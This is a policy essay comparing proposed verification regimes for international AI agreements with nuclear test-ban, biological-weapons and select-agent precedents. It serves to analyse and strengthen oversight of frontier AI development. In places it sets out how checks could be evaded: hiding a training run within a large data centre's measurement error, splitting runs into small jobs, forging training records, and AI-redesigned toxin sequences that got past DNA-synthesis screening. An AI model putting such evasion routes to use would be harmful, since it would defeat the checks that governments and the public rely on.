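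Suppose a state gains 30 points from undetected cheating and loses 20 if caught. It can then expect to gain from cheating if the chance of getting caught is below 60 per cent. If the most access it can safely allow gives only a 40 per cent chance of detection, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if monitoring could reveal compliance and nothing else, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the cheat would gain no head start and both would save the cost of an arms race.

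Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They never managed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks of war material were. Khrushchev later had much the same worry. The 1963 talks are not among these cases but had a similar result, a treaty that covered only the tests states could monitor from abroad.

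Negotiators found a way around this problem in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it couldn't accept them in its own factories. It later devised a sensor to show whether missiles leaving one Soviet plant were of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements aim to build something similar for data centres.

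### A rule that large training runs must be declared

Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a stated amount of compute. Declared runs of any size could go ahead under monitoring, but failing to declare one would be a violation. The declarations are meant to keep either government from being taken by surprise. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match.

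California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If its operator says the chips spent that time answering customers' questions, inspectors have to check how many chips there are, how busy they were and what they were working on. A secret run at the threshold would take about a third of the site's capacity, so inspectors who could account for the site's computing to within 10 per cent would notice it. At a site with a million chips, the same run would take only about 3 per cent of capacity and could go unnoticed within that margin of error. Inspectors also have to find out whether several small jobs were parts of one big run, which may require data on network traffic or the model's weights.

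A rival could use almost all of this information. Daley notes that chip numbers and usage would show how fast a country could mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks were. Network data could expose how a laboratory organises its training, a valuable commercial secret. The same cluster might also serve the military or an intelligence agency. Even a bare list of completed runs would reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. The rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

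Under a test ban, detecting an explosion after it happens is still useful, because a state usually needs several tests to develop an arsenal and can no longer do the rest in secret. An AI developer, however, needs only one successful run and can then copy the weights. Daley says that a system that detects the run only after this has happened provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

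The table assumes a run that takes 90 days and inspectors who see the running total of compute once every 30 days.

| Size of the run | Day it crosses 10²⁶ FLOP | Days left at that point | Worst-case warning with checks every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 75 | 15 | None |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30 | 60 | 30 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 | 81 | 51 days |

The biggest runs, probably the most worrying ones, give the most warning unless the developer has enough chips to finish them much faster. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip use and raise an alert at set fractions of the threshold, which would help with runs only slightly above it. Daley wants continuous monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or loss of market access. Without these measures, even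 51 days could pass in arguments about what the data meant.

### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer could in principle detect violations by itself.

In the first layer, the chips record and certify how they are used. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key that the owner can't read. The signed log could confirm, for example, that a model was produced from particular code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors run a test on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's files. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute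 has used it in a trial with Anthropic. But a government that owns the chips can take them apart, and existing security features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Engineers often can't fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Ansari also considers current versions better suited to tasks on a single chip than to a frontier training run.

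The second layer consists of network taps, separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would check whether the sample matched the declared work. Both sides could examine the devices beforehand and attach some to existing clusters. To capture all the traffic between chips, however, manufacturers would have to redesign the networking hardware around the taps. The developer would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key.

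For the third layer, inspectors would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals to estimate how much computing the chips had done, then compare the estimate with the declared total. These sensors are simpler than taps but less precise, and the imprecision matters a great deal at the million-chip site in the example. Inspectors would also need a separate method to check that the declared work is genuine.

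The other three layers depend on people. The fourth, a whistleblower programme, would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, meet inspectors regularly and report violations anonymously. In the fifth, inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies. The sixth is national intelligence, which includes spying, intercepting communications and hacking, and doesn't require the other side's permission. Governments could start all three fairly quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A large AI project might be hard to keep secret, since OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, but a government could choose a small, loyal team. Intelligence findings are also hard to share. The National Research Council notes that American systems detect nuclear tests better than the international network,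 but secrecy limits how far the United States can use the results in diplomacy.

For now, the six layers offer less security than they seem to, because the three technical ones still need a lot of research. Baker and his colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until that work is done, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on people. A cheat would also look for the weakest point, so excellent checks on declared work would achieve little if it were easy to hide a data centre.

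### Proofs that reveal only compliance

In theory, a mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could serve as an almost perfect sensor, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

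A developer could similarly prove that certain secret code and data had produced certain secret weights using less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But creating such a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. Ansari cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that the method is too inefficient for large training runs.

Shavit prefers to have inspectors repeat parts of the training run on computers that both sides trust. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that they get roughly the same result. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the records for 50 of them are false because the chips were training something else. Repeating 60 intervals gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record and uses 6 per cent of the compute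 of the original run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the developer's side controls what information leaves the building, ideally little more than "pass" or "fail".

This is much more practical, but inspectors need further checks because a developer might be able to forge records that pass the test without doing the training. They also can't require an exact match, because repeating a calculation can give slightly different results. Neither method detects work the developer didn't declare, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips.

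### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreements harder. The AI that helps inspectors spot a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the uncertainty as a reason to insist on stricter checks, which makes the fear of spying worse.

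In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis changes both the least access inspectors need and the most the inspected state will tolerate. Suppose access is measured from 0 to 100, and inspectors need at least 40 while the state will tolerate up to 60. New software lets inspectors manage with 30, but it extracts so much from the data that the state will now tolerate only 25. No level of access then satisfies both sides. If the state would still tolerate 50, the acceptable range would be 20 points wide, as it was before.

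Daley has therefore identified a real risk, but the outcome depends on which limit moves further. Coe and Vaynman expect advances in sensing to help, and say satellites made the first agreement to limit strategic missiles possible. But satellites need no access, so better ones let states ask for less access. Daley's argument is stronger for AI, because monitoring would use data that the inspected side must supply.

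Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The evidence of compliance should be technically separate from other information, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers would test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources. Daley says recent work has reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but not against a determined government. He expects some leakage whatever the design, and intelligence agencies will continue to draw conclusions from other sources.

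He also proposes joint testing before governments commit to fixed positions. Laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. A group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the test ban, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. The 1958 conference is a less encouraging precedent. Soviet and Western experts produced a joint report in one summer, but new American data soon suggested that they had underestimated how hard it was to identify underground tests. The data proved misleading, but only after it had complicated the negotiations. Joint tests would give both sides common facts to start from, though they wouldn't prevent later disputes.

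### Gains made when a model runs

Even if inspectors could measure training compute perfectly, they could still miss large gains in capability, because many models solve harder problems when they can spend longer on each one. A model with a trillion weights uses roughly 2 × 10¹² FLOP to produce one token. An answer that requires 100,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 10²⁶ FLOP would cover 500 million such answers. A developer could have the model generate a hundred times more reasoning per answer without starting any training run that it would have to declare.

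Ansari lists this as one of four loopholes in compute thresholds. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, use distillation or enlarge a model after its initial training. Daley accepts that training compute won't remain a good measure forever, but defends it for now because a large run is fairly visible and produces evidence before the model is finished. The test ban has a milder version of the problem, since states with data from old tests can simulate explosions on computers.

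A rule could cover running models as well as training them, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes large-scale use. But this would make the conflict between transparency and security much worse, because inspectors would have to examine the chips that serve ordinary customers, whose conversations are private. The rule would still miss most smaller-scale use of powerful models.

### Would the leader agree?

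Daley thinks a declaration rule makes sense for rivals who both expect to keep developing AI and don't believe a small lead will become permanent. Each then gains more from knowing what the other is doing than it loses by giving up surprise. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the country in front would have little reason to give the country behind the warning it wanted.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives more reason for optimism on this point, because the follower could in principle offer the leader enough in other areas to make an agreement worthwhile. But it is hard to imagine what Beijing or Washington could offer the other to give up lasting dominance.

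The history of the test ban suggests that rivals can agree to a limit without either accepting second place. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing because they thought it would preserve American superiority. Kennedy signed the treaty anyway, partly to stop other countries, especially China, from developing nuclear weapons. Moscow worried about a West German bomb, and people everywhere feared fallout. The leading AI powers may also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or avoid losing control of their own. A country unsure how long its lead will last has a further reason to want warning of what its rivals are doing. But the 1963 treaty did little to constrain the superpowers, which could continue their arms race by testing underground. A country confident of its lead in AI would probably accept only a rule that did little to slow it down.

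The test ban's remote detection does not carry over to AI, because a training run gives off no signal as distinctive as that of an underground explosion. Verified declarations carry over in part, for very large training runs, but the methods that would protect each side's secrets are not yet ready.

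## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature in 1972, nine years after they agreed to ban only the nuclear tests they could detect from abroad. The convention took effect in 1975 and now has 189 member states.

The convention bans biological agents and toxins by purpose. Many arms control treaties instead limit objects, such as missiles above a certain range, but such limits work poorly for germs because vaccine makers need the same ones as weapon makers. Members may never develop, produce or keep agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but nobody has a peaceful reason to keep ten tonnes.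 The ban applies however someone makes the agent, so it already covers a virus designed with AI, even though negotiators agreed on it before anyone had engineered a bacterium.

A ban based on purpose can still have inspectors, as the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does. But in 1972 the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, thought they had little military value, and didn't consider inspectors worth a long fight. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Nobody did so until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

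### The Soviet programme and an Iraqi factory

The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme as the convention took effect in 1975. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

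The closest thing to a test of whether inspectors could find a hidden biological weapons program took place in Iraq, where UN inspectors looked for one after the Gulf War. They visited a factory called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed, but for years they couldn't prove that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The best evidence came from purchase records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients that bacteria feed on, although its hospitals needed less than a tonne a year. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to making biological weapons. Inspection worked, but it took four years and required powers that only a defeated country would accept.

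### Why the inspection talks failed

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant sites, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks ended. Daley writes that the main disputes were over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

Drug companies had good reason to worry about inspectors. A swipe sample from a drug factory could pick up living cells from which a competitor could grow the company's strain, whereas one from a uranium plant reveals little beyond what the plant enriches. Inspecting biodefence programmes raised the usual conflict between access and secrecy, because a list of the diseases a country is preparing for also shows which ones it is not.

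The dispute over exports was about fairness. Members promise to share biological technology for peaceful uses, and importing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on equipment, while exporting countries wanted to keep setting their own controls. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that, without a protocol, each state still decides what that promise requires. An AI treaty would probably raise the same dispute, since China already objects to American controls on chips.

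American officials also doubted that inspectors would catch cheating. Around 2000, a Pentagon project built a small plant in Nevada that made harmless bacteria, using ordinary commercial equipment that cost about $1.6 million. The purchases raised no alarm. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme. That seems too strong when inspectors have years and import records to work with, as they did at Al Hakam, but it is probably close to the truth for a short routine visit.

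### The talks since 2022, and an offer of AI

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification back on the agenda. In September 2025 President Trump surprised the group's delegates by telling the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. By early December, Fluegel had seen no further action. He urged diplomats to treat the speech as a sign of political interest, since no specialist expected AI to close the verification gap by itself.

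Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* sensibly argues that AI can't create a verification regime that the members haven't agreed to, but could help them collect and compare information. An AI system could search millions of customs records and scientific papers for discrepancies like the one over Iraq's growth medium. But governments would still have to hand over many of the most useful records.

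The working group needs consensus, and Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 per cent of their draft report. None of this is binding unless the delegates accept the whole text, and even then the convention would gain no inspectors. The draft provides for a body to review scientific developments, another to promote cooperation, and another working group to discuss verification. The United States has questioned language about legally binding measures.

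According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), the group's last planned session opened on 7 December 2026, and Guterres told it by video that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. The treaty's members will hold their next review conference in 2027, 26 years after the protocol talks collapsed.

### Silos, fermenters and data centres

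Politics explains much of this record, but Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the technology matters too. They compare technologies on two variables. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access to learn anything. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. The deeper the integration, the more unrelated secrets that access exposes. Agreement is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated.

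Missile silos are easy to monitor because they stay in one place, satellites can photograph them, and no business uses them. Fermenters are harder to monitor because thousands of ordinary companies own these steel tanks, which can grow yeast for beer, cells for a vaccine or anthrax for a weapon.

Daley applies the two variables to the computing behind frontier AI and places it uneasily between missile silos and fermenters. Verification becomes harder once a model exists.

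| | Can an outsider tell forbidden from permitted use? | How deep in civilian industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Easily, from a satellite | Hardly at all |
| Fermenter | Rarely, even from inside | Very deep |
| Large data centre | The building is visible, but its work is not | Deep, though few companies own the largest |
| Trained model | Tests show what it can do, not what its owner intends | Very deep |
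| Use of a model | Sometimes, but only for whoever can read the conversations | Deepest of all |

The sensor that checked Soviet missiles under the 1987 treaty measured neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to explain what AI verification lacks. Trained experts could check the neutron count against an objective standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no comparable measurement that would convince every expert that a model will not cause harm.

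The last row of the table needs some qualification, because a company that runs its own model can see far more of how it is used than a fermenter's manufacturer can. Users sometimes state their purpose outright, and software can screen every conversation. But innocent conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a company handles a billion conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts to make a weapon. If its filter catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it raises about a million false alarms, and only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. Better filters and human review can greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but they don't help if a government runs a model on its own chips or someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

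### What a purpose-based ban would do for AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something close to a purpose-based ban. He asked the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). A few weeks earlier, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) had called proposals of this kind "disconnected from reality".

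Amodei's example would add little law for governments, since the convention already forbids them to make biological weapons by any method. It would mainly affect companies and individuals. The convention requires each member to outlaw biological weapons in its own territory, and many have made them a crime. An AI agreement could similarly require governments to make developers test their models for weapons knowledge and refuse dangerous requests. National authorities can enforce such laws with search warrants and fines, which treaty inspectors cannot use.

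A broader ban, on building AI for hostile purposes, would have much less effect. The convention's reference to quantities gives accusers evidence to cite, because ten tonnes of anthrax is suspicious whatever its owner says. No quantity of a frontier model is suspicious in this way, and the same weights can help one user design a vaccine and another design a weapon, so any developer can truthfully claim a peaceful purpose.

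A ban based on purpose also misses one of the main dangers of AI, which is that a company could cause a disaster by losing control of a model it built for research. The company would have no hostile purpose, so the ban would not cover what it did.

An agreement that rivals could verify would need to define violations by something inspectors can test instead of by purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule that developers must measure how much a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it on a large scale. Inspectors could check whether the tests took place and what the results were, but not whether passing them makes the world safer.

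### Declarations that nobody has to check

Since 1987 the convention's members have exchanged yearly declarations on high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. Diplomats call such exchanges confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For decades fewer than half of the members took part, and in recent years only a little over half have. Nobody formally checks the declarations, and the Soviet Union left its weapons programme out of those it filed in the late 1980s.

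AI developers publish something similar in the system cards for their new models. In November 2026, governments and companies also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six states and ten companies but notes that others could still join, which may explain most of the difference. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

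| | Convention's declarations | System cards | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States | AI developers | Developers and governments |
| When | By 15 April each year | Usually when a model comes out | No deadline |
| Format | Agreed forms | Each developer's own | A standard format, still to be written |
| Outside check | None | Sometimes | "Where appropriate" |
| Who takes part | A little over half of 189 members | Many leading developers | 9 states and 9 companies |

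System cards are in some ways the best of the three. They often include test results on dangerous abilities, whereas a state's declaration mostly lists buildings and programmes. Outsiders can test a released model and compare the results. METR has also examined some of Anthropic's internal evidence, which no one has done for a state's biological declaration. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish reports on new frontier models, so the cards are no longer entirely voluntary. But a company might not publish a card for a model it uses only internally, and it still chooses most of the tests.

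Signatories of the Paris Call promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use, and to share warnings of serious incidents. These promises are useful, and the convention's declarations include nothing like the shutdown commitment. But without common risk limits, a developer could disclose an alarming test result, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to disclose.

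### The case for an unverified ban

Guterres credits the convention with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years. CBW Events says it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people had feared.

The ban can plausibly constrain governments even without inspectors. A government that breaks it has to hide its weapons, so it can't openly threaten anyone with them or train its whole army to use them. It also has to trust everyone who works on them, and one defector can expose the programme, as Pasechnik exposed the Soviet one. When he talked, Britain and the United States could confront Moscow for violating a treaty it had joined, without which the programme would have been legal.

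The convention's success is probably due in part to the weapons' faults. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's troops. The United States gave up biological weapons before the convention existed, and it lost little when the Soviet Union cheated, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Frontier AI is far more useful to governments and companies. A country that kept an unverified promise to stop developing it could fall badly behind one that didn't.

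An unverified ban makes most sense for uses of AI that hardly any government values, such as helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Honest states would lose very little by complying, and the ban would give them a common basis for national laws and for condemning a violator.

A purpose-based ban carries over to AI as a norm and a basis for national laws, but it would not reassure rivals about each other's frontier models, because they cannot tell from a data centre or a file of weights what its owner intends.

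## The US select agent list and lists of dangerous AI models

A government can inspect laboratories within its own borders without negotiating with rivals. The United States does this through the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses laboratories to hold any of more than 80 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The rules apply to anyone who holds something on the list, so inspectors don't have to judge what the owner intends.

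Owning these agents used to be legal. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, for lying to the supplier. Congress regulated transfers of the agents in 1996. In 2002, after someone had mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, it required laboratories to register before possessing them.

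### Registration, inspection and suspension

The 2002 law sets the criteria for the list. For human diseases, the health secretary must consider how badly exposure harms people, how contagious the agent is, how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The agriculture secretary keeps a similar list for threats to crops and livestock. Both departments must review their lists at least every two years, and they publish proposed changes so laboratories can comment. One such proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would also add rules for reporting the discovery of a listed agent.

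The rules exempt small amounts of toxins. For example, a researcher may hold up to a gram of ricin without registering. No amount of plague bacteria is exempt, because a few living cells can grow into any quantity.

Suppose a university wants to study plague. It appoints a responsible official and applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which handles human diseases. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks everyone who will have access for problems such as serious criminal convictions or links to terrorism. The university writes a security plan against theft, a biosafety plan against infections and leaks, and a plan for responding if something goes wrong. Inspectors then visit with a checklist, read the paperwork and interview the staff. If they are satisfied, the university may hold plague, but it must apply again to hold anything else on the list, such as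 anthrax.

Plague also belongs to Tier 1, the tier for agents with the greatest risk of misuse. The university must therefore assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards. It also needs at least three physical barriers between an intruder and the vials.

Inspectors return every three years to decide whether to renew the registration, and at least once in between, often without warning. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, officials can suspend a registration if breaking the rules creates an imminent danger. They revoke it if a laboratory is unwilling or unable to follow the rules and so threatens public safety, or if it can't keep the material secure even in storage. After a suspension or revocation, the laboratory has to stop using the agents immediately.

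About 300 organisations were registered in 2016. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230, just over half of them with Tier 1 agents. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. The programme denied access to 18 people, and 8,902 had active clearances. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses, but eight of the losses were record-keeping errors and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, none of which made anyone ill or spread disease outside a laboratory.

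The programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, and none in 2024. Ten in 14 years is about 0.7 a year, and at that rate about half of all years would have none, so the 2024 figure doesn't mean that officials have become more lenient.

### Does licensing work?

In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the programme as a possible model for AI regulation. They used official reports, academic work and interviews with three former CDC officials, and concluded that the programme had probably made the country safer. They treated the 10 suspended or revoked registrations as a sign that some laboratories would take serious risks if nobody could stop them.

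They also cite the programme's record on restricted experiments, which need separate approval even in a registered laboratory. Some experiments that make a pathogen resistant to a drug are restricted. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests to do experiments that might count as restricted. Officials decided that 20 were restricted, and refused eight because the results could have made a human disease harder to control.

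These figures show that the regulator refuses some people, but they do not measure how many accidents or thefts this prevented. All three interviewees had worked for the agency they were assessing, though one now holds a senior post at a laboratory it inspects. She thought the process necessary but said one of her researchers faced a year's wait for registration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 per cent of select agent researchers said the rules had affected their ability to work with others, and about 40 per cent had spent research money on security. It remains unclear whether the programme has held back defensive research overall.

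The strongest part of the case is that dangerous germs and AI models can both create risks before anyone sells or releases them. Governments regulate most products at the point of sale, because a product such as a car can't injure the public while it is still being designed. A dangerous germ can escape or reach someone who would misuse it as soon as a laboratory has it, so the licence has to cover research as well. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI, because someone can steal a model's weights before the developer has released anything. Anderson-Samways and Acharya therefore see the programme as a good precedent for licensing AI developers. They also note that the programme's own staff carry out its inspections, and that most of them have enough expertise. That would be harder for AI, because governments struggle to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

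### Germs that are not on the list

Anderson-Samways and Acharya mainly criticize the list for covering agents already known to be dangerous. They think the greatest biological risks come from engineered pathogens that don't exist yet. A laboratory that altered an unlisted virus until it spread easily between people could create something worse than anything on the list without having to register. The United States reviews some of this work separately, under its gain-of-function policy. The select agent rules do cover a few engineered agents, such as certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, but only after someone identified the danger and added them to the rules.

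Canada combines a list with a broader duty to assess risk. Its law sorts pathogens into groups by how much harm they could do to individuals and to public health, and names known members of each group. A new virus can therefore belong to a group before anyone adds it to the list. To get a licence, a laboratory has to assess how someone could misuse its research, from the planning stage to the use of the results, and explain how it will control the risks. Stricter rules still apply to the most dangerous known pathogens.

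The Canadian system is better suited to new agents, but it depends on people's judgement. One expert might put the chance that an experiment produces a pandemic virus at one in ten, and another at one in ten thousand, and an inspector has no way to test who is right before the experiment. Several people have proposed making the American programme more like Canada's, without success. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect this is because inspectors lack the expertise, or because the CDC fears liability if it gets an assessment wrong. For AI, they recommend checklists for known hazards and case-by-case assessment for the rest. They would consider slowing or pausing development where an assessment is too uncertain to rely on.

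### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also rely on lists. Customers submit a genetic sequence online and receive the DNA by post. Before making the DNA, many companies compare the sequence and the protein it would produce with databases of known pathogens and toxins. They check the protein too because different DNA sequences can produce the same one. If the match is close enough, someone reviews the order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* adds that companies check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

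Comparing sequences works only if a dangerous sequence looks like a listed one. AI tools can now design variants of a protein that have much less similar sequences but may still do the same thing. In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and tested whether the companies' screening would detect the new versions. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences got through.

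In a larger study with less extreme results, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that some of the screening tools they tested could not reliably detect redesigned proteins. After the makers updated their software, the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work and did not make any of the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been dangerous.

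In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested the updated tools under harder conditions. Two of the four still worked well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. They conclude that updated screening is effective against the design tools in wide use today. But it would fail if future tools could design working proteins that looked far less like the originals.

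*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that companies instead screen for what a protein would do, starting with toxins because they are the simplest case. This would also help with harmful sequences that may not come from a pathogen, a problem raised in *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. No such system is ready for companies to use, and Wittmann and colleagues doubt that a short piece of DNA always contains enough information to predict its function. Screeners would probably also need to know about the customer and their other orders.

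### Listing models by name

A list for AI could name models, capabilities or the people allowed to use them. For 18 days in June 2026, the United States had a list of models with two entries, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are versions of the same Anthropic model. Fable has safeguards that stop it from answering many questions about cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations get access.

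On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that blocking models on these grounds would halt nearly all new releases. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The controls on Fable ended on 30 June, as reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

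A government can list models by name quickly, and nobody can dispute which models are on the list. But if Anthropic was right, the order restricted one company's model while the same ability remained available from other companies. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's letter gave no technical details that outsiders could check. The order also lacked published criteria like those for select agents. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

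The names on a list of AI models also go out of date much faster. Officials review the select agent list every two years, but Anthropic replaced both listed models twice in about five months. A developer can also change a model by training it further, and someone then has to decide whether the old name still applies.

### Listing capabilities

A list of capabilities would cover new models without anyone having to add each one, just as screening DNA by function would catch new proteins. Anthropic's safety policy already works this way. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, the company tested how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Experts tried to misuse the model, Anthropic ran automated tests, and biologists worked with AI specialists in an exercise to see whether models could match human experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*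 reports that the model was more capable than its predecessor but still below the policy's next risk tier, so the company kept the same safeguards.

Such thresholds are hard to measure. Suppose 40 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and another 40 attempt it without. If eight succeed with the model and four without it, the model may have doubled the success rate. But if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in either direction about a third of the time. A bigger trial would be more informative but take longer, and the developer might have a newer model by the time it ended.

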